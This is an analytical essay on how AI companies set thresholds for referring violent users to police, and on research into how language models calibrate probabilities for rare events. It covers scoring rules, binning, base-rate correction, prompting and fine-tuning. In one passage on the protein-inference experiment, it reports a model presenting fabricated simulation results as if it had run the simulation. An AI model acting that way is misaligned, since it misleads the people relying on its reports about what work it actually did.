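The eight deaths at Tumbler Ridge are the first reason to lower the threshold. If a missed mass killing is 10,000 times as bad as a quiet check of police records, the check is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is at least 1 in 10,000. In the invented example, the probability after the first round of review is about 1 in 140, far above that. Police will not be able to stop every attacker they hear about, but even if a check would prevent only one attack in five, the threshold would rise only to about 1 in 2,000, still well below 1 in 140.

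This argument depends on the check being quiet. If a referral leads to an armed stop, and a missed killing is only 100 times as bad as stopping an innocent person at gunpoint, the threshold is about 1 per cent, so 1 in 140 is too low. OpenAI decides whether to refer, but the police decide how to respond, so the company is setting a threshold for an action whose harm it doesn't control. The Kenwood student is now in therapy and avoids the benches where he was sitting.

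A lower threshold is therefore easier to defend if the company tells police how uncertain each referral is. An officer told only that OpenAI has reported a future mass shooter may send an armed team. The officer can start with a records check if the company explains that the conversation is alarming, that most similar ones lead to nothing, and that it knows nothing about the user's access to weapons. The direct contacts that O'Leary promised to set up in Canada could help if the people at both ends discuss probabilities as well as names.

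A lower threshold reduces privacy even when the police never visit anyone. People tell ChatGPT about their anger and their fantasies partly because they don't expect anyone to read them. With a lower threshold, strangers read more of these conversations, and more of the conversations end up in police files. OpenAI's separate policy on government data requests allows disclosure without the usual legal process if the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). When the company contacts the police on its own initiative, there is no official request for anyone to challenge. The harm to each person may be small, but in the invented example half a million harmless people have their conversations read every year to find 45 attackers.

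Users may also change what they say. If fear of the police leads a third of future attackers to hide their plans from the chatbot, the screen in the example flags 30 of them instead of 45. Many harmless people with violent thoughts would also stop talking, including some whom the chatbot might have persuaded to see a therapist. The size of this effect is hard to guess, but it would be greatest if referrals were frequent and widely publicised. This is a drawback of asking OpenAI to make more referrals and be more open about them.

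Some responses don't involve the police. Since July 2026 OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, and in April it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact for when they may need support. A parent can quickly find out whether a teenager is writing a horror story, and this is usually less dangerous than a visit from armed police. But a parent may be the intended victim, or may refuse to believe the warning. Automatically ending a chat does even less harm if the alarm is false, so it can justify a very low threshold, though like a ban it ends contact with the user and stops further evidence from coming in.

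Companies are likely to move toward referring more users to the police, for reasons that have little to do with the merits of these arguments. They hear more about missed attacks, which lead to deaths, lawsuits and pressure from ministers, than about needless referrals, which usually frighten one person who may never learn why the police came. A company that responds to the complaints it hears will keep lowering its threshold, and unless it counts false referrals, it can't tell when it has gone too far.

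## Calibration training and the extreme tail

Developers can train language models to give better-calibrated probabilities, and this works fairly well for events that happen about one time in ten. There is little evidence that it works for much rarer events.

### Scoring a probability

Calibration training uses a large set of questions whose answers the trainers know and the model does not, such as whether a company went bankrupt after the model's training cut-off. The model reads the evidence available at the time and states a probability. A scoring rule compares that probability with the outcome, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that score well.

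The outcomes must not leak to the model before it makes its forecasts. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that later information can slip into the evidence, and that a model may have read the outcome during its original training. Such leaks could be especially misleading for catastrophes, because people write far more about the ones that happened than about the ones that didn't.

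The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The log score, written as a penalty, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. The same forecast scores 0.11 if the event happens and 2.3 if it doesn't, and a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. Lower is better for both scores. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) cites forecasting studies that have used each score as a training reward.

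Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. If the true probability is q and the stated one is p, the average extra cost is:

Brier: (p − q)²

Log: q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

| True probability | Stated probability | Extra Brier cost | Extra log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
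| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.00009 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.0004 |

Mistaking a probability of 1 in 100 for 1 in 10,000, or the reverse, adds about 0.0001 to the Brier score, a hundredth of the penalty for saying 60 per cent when the true probability is 50 per cent. Yet if the escalation threshold is 1 in 1,000, either mistake leads to the wrong decision. The log score is more sensitive to these errors, but its penalties also become tiny as the probabilities shrink.

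Suppose a needless escalation carries a loss of t and a missed event a loss of 1 − t, so that the escalation threshold is t. If the stated probability is p and the true probability is q, the error changes the decision only when t lies between them, and the wrong decision then adds an average loss equal to the difference between t and q. Adding up these losses with equal weight over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives half of (p − q)². The Brier score therefore weights all thresholds equally, and those below 1 per cent make up only a hundredth of the range. The log score weights each threshold by 1 / (t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1 in 10,000 counts about 2,500 times as much as one of 50 per cent.

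### Bins and quiet cases

Expected calibration error measures calibration alone, whereas the Brier and log scores also reflect discrimination. Testers sort forecasts into bins by stated probability and find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used ten equal-width bins to check models' estimates of how often AI agents succeed at computer-security tasks. The errors for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. The lowest bin covers every forecast from 0 to 10 per cent.

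Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 100 to events whose true probability is 1 in 10,000, and 1 in 10,000 to events whose true probability is 1 in 100. If both groups are the same size and fall in the same bin, the average forecast in that bin is 0.505 per cent. Over enough cases, the share of events that happen is also 0.505 per cent, so the calibration error is zero even though the model has ranked the events in the wrong order.

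Narrower bins would expose this mistake, but they would also contain fewer cases. In *EVEREST* (2026), which describes a model that forecasts solar flares, only eight test forecasts were above 80 per cent, and a flare occurred in all eight cases. Because the forecasts averaged about 81 per cent, the calibration error in that range was 0.19. But even with perfect calibration, all eight forecasts would come true about one time in five. *EVEREST* reasonably attributes the error to the small sample, but it also calls the model highly trustworthy in this range, and eight cases are too few to establish that.

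For rare events, the number of cases needed is easy to work out. If an event has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3:

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

This is the source of the 2 per cent limit for NORAD's 147 possible threats. A bound of one in a million needs about three million cases without an event. A watch centre that makes one judgement a night would take more than 8,000 years to collect them. The Illinois computing centre would receive that many alerts in three weeks to four months, but someone would have to confirm that each was harmless. Showing that a forecast of one in a million is right to within a factor of about two takes roughly ten events, and so about ten million cases.

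Because the cases must be independent, three million readings from one sensor during a quiet month would not be enough.

### Training on supply-chain disruptions

*Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) comes from Lightning Rod Labs, a company that trains forecasting models. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 4,972 questions about 25 countries and 88 products, with the log score as the reward. For each question, the model received recent news and the current value of an index of supply disruption, and had to forecast whether the index would jump the following month. They then tested it on 452 questions from later months.

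| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Disruptions among its top tenth of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.079 | 0.053 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 0.130 | 9% |
| Same model before training | 0.143 | 0.174 | 13% |
| Always 14.9%, the rate in the training questions | 0.095 | 0.045 | – |

The paper does not report the calibration error in the last row, which is the gap between 14.9 per cent and the 10.4 per cent of test questions in which a disruption happened. This error is slightly lower than the trained model's, so the fall from 0.174 to 0.053 could come mostly from learning how common disruptions are. The last column is better evidence that the model learned something from the news, because disruptions were more than three times as common among its highest forecasts as in the whole test.

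GPT-5 and the untrained model would both have got better Brier scores by ignoring the news and repeating the base rate. Their calibration errors were also larger than 0.104, the share of questions with a disruption. Underestimates alone cannot produce an error that large, so both models must have overestimated the risk in at least part of the test. Striking news stories may have moved them too far from the base rate. An automated check of the models' written reasoning fits this explanation. The share of answers that explicitly used a base rate rose from 9 per cent before training to 50 per cent afterwards, although nobody had told the model to use one.

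The disruptions were not rare. Turtel and colleagues defined one as a monthly rise in the index of at least one standard deviation, which would happen in about 16 per cent of months if monthly changes followed a bell curve. The test contained about 47 disruptions, enough to check a forecast of 10 per cent but far too few to check one of 1 in 10,000.

The same training would work badly for events that really are that rare. A set of 4,972 questions about events with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would contain no events about 61 per cent of the time, and lowering the forecast would then always improve the reward, down to a forecast of zero. If the set contained one event, the observed rate would be about 1 in 5,000, twice the true figure. Trainers can add more examples of the rare event, but they then have to adjust the model's scores to match the event's real prevalence.

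### Adjusting the answers afterwards

Developers can also leave the model as it is and correct its answers. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits a curve to past forecasts and their outcomes. In terms of odds, the correction is:

new odds = k × (old odds)^a

Here k and a are constants chosen to give past forecasts the best possible score. Temperature scaling is a simpler version with k = 1. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a collection of eleven analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of forecasting bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

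Such a curve can make very low forecasts worse, because it applies the same two constants to every forecast. If a = 0.8 and k = 1, the correction lowers 80 per cent to a sensible-looking 75 per cent, but it also raises 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 5,700, enough to cross an escalation threshold of 1 in 10,000. Hardly any of the past forecasts used to fit the constants will have concerned events this rare.

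Models' calibration errors seem to differ across the probability range. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions, giving them summaries of news published before each question closed. The models were fairly well calibrated for forecasts below 10 per cent and generally overconfident above that. GPT-4.1 stayed close to perfectly calibrated up to about 70 per cent, while Qwen3-32B sometimes gave near-certain forecasts for events that happened about half the time. A single exponent that corrects the high forecasts would therefore distort low ones that need little correction.

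Lu read these patterns from plots, and "below 10 per cent" covers a wide range of risks. Even if all 464 questions had concerned very unlikely events and none had happened, the 95 per cent upper bound on the event rate would be about 0.6 per cent. The result is encouraging for forecasts of 5 per cent but doesn't extend to forecasts of 1 in 10,000.

A more flexible correction can take the question into account. Dai and colleagues trained a small language model to read a question and another model's forecast, and to return a corrected probability. It learned from both outcomes and the spread of human forecasts. The human forecasts could help with rare events, because a crowd's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is informative even when the event doesn't happen. However, the researchers received the Metaculus forecasts in a hundred bins, so forecasts of 0.9 per cent and 0.001 per cent probably looked the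 same. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) addresses the tail separately.

Many bot makers take a cruder approach and forbid extreme probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 38 per cent of the winners in an autumn 2025 tournament capped their bots' probabilities at a minimum or maximum, and that winners who did so tended to score better. Caps make sense in a tournament, where one misread question can undo months of small gains. A minimum of 1 per cent adds at most 0.0001 to the average Brier score on questions whose true probability is lower than that. But a triage model with the same minimum would escalate every signal if its threshold were 1 in 10,000.

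The survey of bot makers also found that those who explicitly calculated base rates tended to do better. Forty per cent of the top fifteen winners did this, compared with 7 per cent of the bottom half, though the successful teams may simply have been more careful about everything. In separate experiments, prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did worse than others, so telling a model to reason in a Bayesian way may be less useful than making it look up a frequency.

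### Forecasting benchmarks in 2026

The best-known public test is ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases. It compares models with the public and with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101.

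In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the models had probably closed the gap. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the models had kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. On Metaculus's own questions, its professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026.

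Forecasters can also make a good prior worse by adjusting it, a problem that matters more for base rates. On market questions, they see a recent market price, which works much like a stated prior. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that repeating this price would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's scale, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so the price helped them greatly, but they would have done better still by repeating it. Among 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons, although one AI system and the superforecasters came close.

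About half of the market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent, so the benchmark includes many improbable events. But the published results do not distinguish events with a 3 per cent probability from those with a 0.03 per cent probability. If a quarter of the questions concerned events with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and a model gave each a probability of 1 in 100, its average Brier score would worsen by about 0.000025. The superforecasters' lead over the market was 0.0173, about 700 times as large. A model could therefore match the superforecasters' score while overestimating the probability of every such rare event a hundredfold.

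A model can also be well calibrated without much forecasting skill. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events. The selected models were better calibrated than the market, yet bets based on their forecasts lost money on average, even for GPT-5, which had the best returns. These results do not separate out questions with probabilities below 1 per cent either, so parity with superforecasters is very weak evidence that a model's one-in-a-million forecasts are accurate.

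### When growth stops

Yes-or-no questions leave out the size of an event, which can matter as much as whether it happens. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to forecast quantities such as the number of measles cases several months ahead. They found that more capable models often made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly fall.

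They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by an index that combines many benchmarks. Each model gave its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for every quantity. If a model is well calibrated, the outcome falls below its 90th percentile nine times in ten.

The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which applies the Brier score to every possible threshold and adds up the results. Suppose 200 people catch measles, and a model's 90th percentile is 400. For every threshold between 200 and 400, the model gave at least a 10 per cent probability to something that did not happen. Each of those 200 thresholds adds at least 0.1² = 0.01 to the score, for a total of at least 2. If the 90th percentile is 40,000, the thresholds between 200 and 40,000 add at least 398. A Brier score for the single question "Will there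 be more than 300 cases?" could be the same for both forecasts.

The table shows the correlation between model capability and accuracy at long range. A correlation of 1 would mean that more capable models were always more accurate, and −1 would mean that they were always less accurate.

| Series | Correlation | Chosen or built so that growth breaks? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics from simulated strategy games | −0.42 | No |
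| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | Yes |
| Simulated steady growth, then a crash | +0.61 | Yes |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 | Yes |
| House prices in 19 American cities after 2005 | −0.67 | Yes |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | Yes |
| Measles in American states, 1928–1962 | −0.42 | No |
| Recent American influenza seasons | +0.14 (could be chance) | No |

Better models did better when growth had been steady before the crash, so a crash alone did not produce the effect. The effect also did not appear for every disease. At short range, better models were more accurate on measles (correlation 0.64) and in the strategy games (0.67).

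According to Merrill and colleagues, stronger models are better at spotting accelerating growth and extrapolate it further. The 90th percentile of their forecasts rises with the projected curve, while the 10th hardly moves. When the growth trend breaks, the high forecast can be wrong by an enormous amount. Most of the change in scores came from the 90th percentile, which supports this account.

An experiment with four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 separated the effect of model size from that of the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It compared models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after that training. The models continued 100 simulated epidemics as plain strings of numbers. At the longest forecast range, the later training made the error at least ten times as large in 41 per cent of epidemics for the smaller model and 63 per cent for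 the larger one. It did so in none of the series with steady growth. Both size and later training therefore contributed, though the experiment can't show which part of the later training was responsible. The largest errors were predictions far beyond the simulated populations of at most a million people, but the models were not told that the numbers represented people.

Telling the models what the numbers meant sometimes helped. Naming the country and start date changed the Covid correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, perhaps partly because the models had been trained on text about the pandemic. Saying that the measles figures described a communicable disease moved the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the series made no difference for hyperinflation, although the four models asked about these periods identified the economic crisis in 46 of 48 answers. In one forecast for Brazil,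 Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize (currency reform)" but still followed the trend, giving a median about seven million times too high. It apparently gave too little weight to the possibility it had raised, much as GPT-4o failed to use its own 2 per cent base rate for veterinary students.

Results in the paper's appendix complicate its conclusion. Outcomes should fall below the models' 90th percentile 90 per cent of the time, but they did so only 61 per cent of the time in the strategy games and 21 per cent for measles at 16 weeks. The usual error was to set that percentile too low. More capable models set it higher and came closer to 90 per cent, but they got worse average scores because their occasional overshoots were so large. At least three models had average errors above 100,000 measles cases, while some of the best had errors of about 400.

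The more capable models also had better Brier scores on measles at every threshold the researchers tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring the whole distribution, or using Brier scores at several high thresholds. The measles results suggest that Brier scores would reveal the problem only if some thresholds were far above the usual outcomes.

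Which score matters depends on the decision. A health agency deciding whether to warn hospitals needs the probability that cases will pass a certain level, and the more capable models estimated this better. An agency deciding how many beds to prepare for a bad season might use the 90th percentile, and a figure a thousand times too high would be useless. The paper's subtitle, that more capable models "Make Worse Forecasts When It Matters Most", is fair for such planning but seems wrong for many decisions about whether to issue a warning.

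It is also unclear how often the problem would occur in practice. The Covid, housing and hyperinflation series all come from periods in which growth reversed, so the base rate of a reversal in those tests was 100 per cent. A model that assigns the correct probability to continued growth will look too bold in these tests, just as a doctor who uses correct base rates will look too cautious when tested only on patients with rare diseases. The measles and game results avoid this problem, but their correlations have wide margins of error. Without the three Mistral models, the measles correlation shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20, which could easily be due to chance.

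Most of the real-data tests also ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers let three strong models reason at length about 300 measles series, long-range accuracy hardly changed, so limited reasoning is probably not the main cause. More capable models released since then may behave differently.

The percentiles stop at the 90th, so the study tests very large outcomes but no probabilities below 10 per cent. It shows that a model can answer a threshold question well and still badly misjudge how large an event might be. According to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to add percentile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026, which should show whether the problem also occurs in live forecasts.

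### A scoring rule for rare probabilities

Some researchers need to score probabilities far below 1 per cent because they are estimating how often a language model itself will behave unusually. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that with enough use, behaviour that nobody saw during development is likely to appear. A triage model that ignores one in 100,000 alerts could pass every ordinary test and still ignore ten in a million.

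Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a scoring rule for such estimates. It adds up errors over thresholds, as in the derivation of the Brier score above, but gives each threshold t a weight of:

1 / (t + ε)^α

A larger α puts more weight on tiny thresholds. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when an estimate is exactly zero, which often happens when a method finds no examples of the event. The researchers then rescale each result by the true probability, so that a tenfold error receives about the same penalty whether that probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion.

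The choice of α also determines whether overestimates or underestimates receive the larger penalty. The table gives the penalties for hundredfold errors when the true probability is 1 in 10,000, leaving out the small effect of ε.

| Scoring rule | Stated as 1 in 100 | Stated as 1 in 1,000,000 | More costly error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | Overestimate, by 10,000 times |
| Log | 0.0095 | 0.00036 | Overestimate, by 26 times |
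| New rule, α = 1.5 | 16.2 | 16.2 | Neither |
| New rule, α = 2 | 3.6 | 94 | Underestimate, by 26 times |

For a fixed, very small true probability, the log score penalises a hundredfold overestimate more on average than a hundredfold underestimate. It is known for punishing underestimates because the penalty is very large when a supposedly impossible event happens, but such events are so rare that they add little to the average. When a missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm, a value of α above 1.5 better reflects the consequences.

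Parulekar and Liu tested the rule on very small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated the probability that a random input would make the model choose a particular next word or word fragment, for cases with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. When α was 1.5, their estimation method beat an older one in two of the three models and roughly tied it in the other. When α was 2, which penalizes underestimates more heavily, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate.

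Their method estimates such small probabilities by breaking an event into stages. For instance, if a case has a 1 in 10 chance of passing each of six stages, it has a 1 in a million chance of passing all six. A researcher can estimate the probability of passing each stage from a fairly small sample, keep the cases that pass, and generate variations of them for the next stage. This avoids millions of ordinary samples, but errors in how the method generates the variations can bias the final estimate.

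The researchers checked the estimates against reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs for each type of text. An event with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in that many samples, so the reference values for the rarest events are themselves uncertain.

The rule is much harder to use for real-world events. Its rescaling requires the true probability, which nobody has for a missile attack. Without the rescaling, the rule can still score individual outcomes. But with α at 2, a forecast of one in a million gets a penalty of about a million if the event happens and a very small one if it doesn't. The average score then depends almost entirely on whether the test includes such an event, and a test of a few thousand cases usually won't.

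## Correcting for the base rate, and events that have none

Developers rarely have enough examples of real catastrophes to teach a model how often they happen. They can instead train it on a mixture with plenty of real cases, so that it learns what one looks like, and then correct its estimates for the true base rate.

### Shifting the prior

The correction is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

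corrected log-odds = model's log-odds + true prior log-odds − training prior log-odds

Suppose a model is trained on equal numbers of real and harmless alarms and gives a new alarm a score of 0.99, but in use only 1 alarm in 100,000 is real. To correct the score, take its log-odds, ln 99 = 4.595, subtract the log-odds of a real alarm in the training data, which are 0, and add the log-odds of a real alarm in use, ln(1/99,999) = −11.513. The result is −6.918, or odds of about 1 to 1,010, so the probability that the alarm is real is about 0.1 per cent.

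*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) credits this kind of correction to a 2002 paper by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker. The correction assumes that real alarms look the same in use as they did in training, that harmless ones do too, and that only the proportions of the two differ. This assumption fails if attackers have changed their methods, or if the harmless training cases looked unusually suspicious, like those in Amazon's test of its security agent.

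The correction also needs very precise scores:

| Score on balanced data | Probability if 1 in 100,000 is real |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 1% |
| 0.9999 | 9% |
| 0.99999 | 50% |

If a language model answers in whole percentages and stops at 99, its corrected score can never exceed 0.1 per cent, however strong the evidence. A score of 0.99999 is hard to justify because it implies a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 300,000 harmless cases without a false alarm to support that rate.

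For a general-purpose language model, nobody knows the training prior, because the model did not learn from labelled alarms in a fixed ratio. If its estimates already partly account for rarity, the formula will count that rarity twice. Atwell and colleagues got around this by prompting models for their priors, along with the two likelihoods and the posterior, on tasks such as predicting how a negotiation would end. They corrected the priors using known outcomes, then multiplied the odds of each posterior by the same factor that the correction had applied to the odds of its prior. This reduced the gap between the model's posterior and the one that Bayes' rule gives from its prior and likelihoods. Correcting the prior alone widened the gap.

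The formula narrows the gap without repairing the models' neglect of the prior, because it replaces a wrong prior with the right one but leaves any error in weighing the evidence unchanged. Suppose a model states a prior of 1 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 10 and a posterior of 50 per cent. Its prior and likelihood ratio imply a posterior of only 9 per cent. If the true prior is 1 in 10,000, the correction lowers the stated posterior to 1 per cent and the implied one to 0.1 per cent. The gap shrinks from 41 percentage points to less than one, but the model's odds are still ten times too high.

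### Prompts

An easier option is to change the question. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer recommends natural frequencies, which are counts of cases instead of percentages. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025) describes adding this advice to a probability puzzle. ChatGPT solved the puzzle twice, once with Bayes' theorem and once by counting 1,000 cases. Gemini imagined 100 scenarios but kept using percentages, and it reached the right conclusion by a faulty argument. One puzzle can't measure how much the advice helps. The mammography problem already used counts, and ChatGPT-3.5 still answered 40 to 50 per cent on its second attempt.

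With rare events, the imagined population has to be large. A launch from Site 7 happens on 1 night in 100,000, so none of Gemini's 100 scenarios would contain one. Ten million nights would contain 100 launches, 99 of them detected, and about 20,000 false alarms, so about 0.5 per cent of the alarms would be real.

Bini and colleagues tried to correct the errors they had found by telling models to think of themselves as rational investors. Across twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers to ten belief questions by 3.3 percentage points, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Only one of the ten questions concerned base rate neglect. They also tried longer prompts on three questions about gambles. A four-step procedure for choosing rationally did not help, and a summary of typical human mistakes, with an instruction to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers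 by about 29 points. Listing the mistakes may make models more likely to repeat them, though Bini and colleagues suspect information overload.

Warnings about bias can backfire on questions closer to triage as well. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on judgment problems involving base-rate errors and other biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Accuracy was 4.4 points lower with corrective prompts than with prompts that encouraged the bias. Steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, worked better. It cut biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent across all the types of bias they studied, but steering one model away from judgment biases lowered its scores on other benchmarks by up to 19 points.

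Using that steering for triage would be risky. Huang and colleagues found the steering direction by comparing pairs of prompts. Their corrective prompt for judgment problems included the warning that "prior examples of similar situations do not reliably predict future performance". That is reasonable advice against stereotyping, but base rates are calculated from prior examples of similar situations.

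### Separate questions, one calculation

A developer can ask the model for the prior and each likelihood separately and combine them with a program, rather than asking for better reasoning in general. A person can then see which number is wrong. When Vitali and Banaji used this method, their models put one likelihood at exactly zero almost every time, so the answers need checking.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models gave contradictory answers less often when related questions shared a conversation. They asked for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 95 per cent with critics, and checked the answers for contradictions. In separate chats, the models' answers were contradictory in more than half of the scenarios on nearly every type of test. In a single chat, this happened in 10 per cent of scenarios for Gemini 2.5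 Pro and in one out of 30 for the smaller Gemma 4. A shared conversation is not a complete solution, because a model can make a new answer agree with an earlier mistake.

Current models can do the arithmetic when they are given the numbers. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins and laboratory tests, so that no model could have memorised the answers, and supplied every prior and likelihood. Models that answered immediately were often far from the correct posterior. With reasoning switched on, they were almost exact after as many as six test results, and the remaining errors were calculation errors.

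In a harder version of the experiment, the likelihoods had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and reported made-up results as if it had. When it could run code, it wrote a proper simulation and matched the ideal answer. A triage system should therefore let the model run code. The experiment doesn't test extreme priors, because each protein problem had eight possible answers with an average prior of 12.5 per cent, but a program can multiply by much smaller priors just as reliably.

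### Training on Bayesian answers

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined models from an earlier study of flight recommendations that two of them co-wrote. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. One version of Google's Gemma 2 was trained on the users' true choices. Another was trained on the recommendations, including the mistaken ones, of a program that applies Bayes' rule to the rounds so far. On new cases, the version trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the Bayesian recommendation 84 per cent of the time, the version trained on true choices 69 per cent, and the original model close to the 33 per cent expected by chance.

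The model learns more from the Bayesian program's fallible recommendations than from the true choices because the true choice often depends on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet, whereas the recommendation reflects only the available evidence. When the second version was wrong, it usually leaned towards the Bayesian program's second choice.

This advantage could be much larger for rare events. If an alarm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, the outcome is nearly always "harmless", and a model trained on outcomes would need thousands of them to learn the rate. A Bayesian teacher would label every such alarm 0.1 per cent, so each example would contain the correct probability. The teacher would need the correct prior, however. Nobody seems to have tried this method, and the flight study trained models on choices rather than tiny probabilities.

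Atwell and colleagues trained a small Llama model to prefer posteriors that agreed with its own stated priors and likelihoods, and its inconsistency fell. This training needs no outside teacher, but if a model's prior for attacks is too high, the training would only make its posteriors more consistent with that prior.

### Balanced outcome correction

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a second, simpler program to predict when the model is wrong. The language model reads a text, such as a patient's notes, and predicts whether the event will happen. The second program reads the same text and the model's reasoning, and reverses any prediction it classifies as a mistake. The idea is that right and wrong predictions are more evenly balanced than events and non-events, and so easier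 to learn from.

| Event | Base rate | Precision before and after | Sensitivity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint that wins compensation | 21.5% | 31.1%, 31.1% | 39.1%, 39.1% |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 22.2% | 31.6%, 35.6% | 16.0%, 45.3% |
| Cardiac arrest in hospital | 2.3% | 3.7%, 4.4% | 42.5%, 42.5% |

For cardiac arrest, the correction cut false alarms from about 440 to 370 among 1,787 patients. The likelihood ratio of an alarm rose from about 1.7 to 2.0, which would hardly matter if the event had a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Bulgakov and Turchin report the best of ten combinations of program and cut-off, apparently chosen using the test cases, so part of the gain may be luck.

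The balance that gives the method its name depends on starting with a poor model. In the cardiac arrest test, the language model was right 74 per cent of the time, which left plenty of mistakes to learn from. A model with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would be right about 999 times in 1,000, and its mistakes would be nearly as scarce as the rare event.

The claimed savings also need care, because Bulgakov and Turchin assume that treatment always prevents a return to hospital and costs 2 per cent as much as the return. Under this assumption, the correction raises savings from 15 to 43 per cent. But by their formula, treating every patient without using a model would save 91 per cent, because the average patient's risk is 22 per cent, far above the 2 per cent threshold at which treatment starts to save money.

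The cardiac arrests are the rarest real events in any of these tests. The prior-shift formula works at any base rate if its assumption holds, but there is no evidence on how well the prompts, the training methods or this correction work at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, let alone 1 in a million.

### Choosing comparable cases

All of these corrections need a base rate, and an event can have several, depending on the reference class, which is the group of cases used to calculate the rate. Suppose a rocket site has launched on 4 of the last 4,000 nights, and 3 of those launches came on the 200 nights that followed a public threat. If there was a threat yesterday, the base rate for tonight is 1 in 1,000 when the reference class is all nights, and 3 in 200 when it is only the nights after a threat.

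The narrower class is better here, because a threat plausibly matters and 200 nights is a usable number. Narrowing it again to Thursdays would leave about 29 nights and perhaps no launches. The narrower class already includes the threat, so the analyst must not also count the threat as evidence. Starting from 1 in 1,000 and updating on the threat gives 1.5 per cent, the same as starting from 3 in 200. Starting from 3 in 200 and then updating on the threat counts it twice and gives 19 per cent.

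A prompt can lead a model to use the wrong reference class. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to start with the prior probability of a condition "in the general population". That suits a screening programme, but heart attacks are far more common among people who come to an emergency department with chest pain.

Often no single reference class is right. An analyst can at least choose the candidate classes before seeing the alarm, then work through the decision with each. If the threshold for a telephone call is a probability of 1 in 10,000, both of the rocket site's base rates justify the call, and the choice between them matters only for more drastic steps.

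### When the event has never happened

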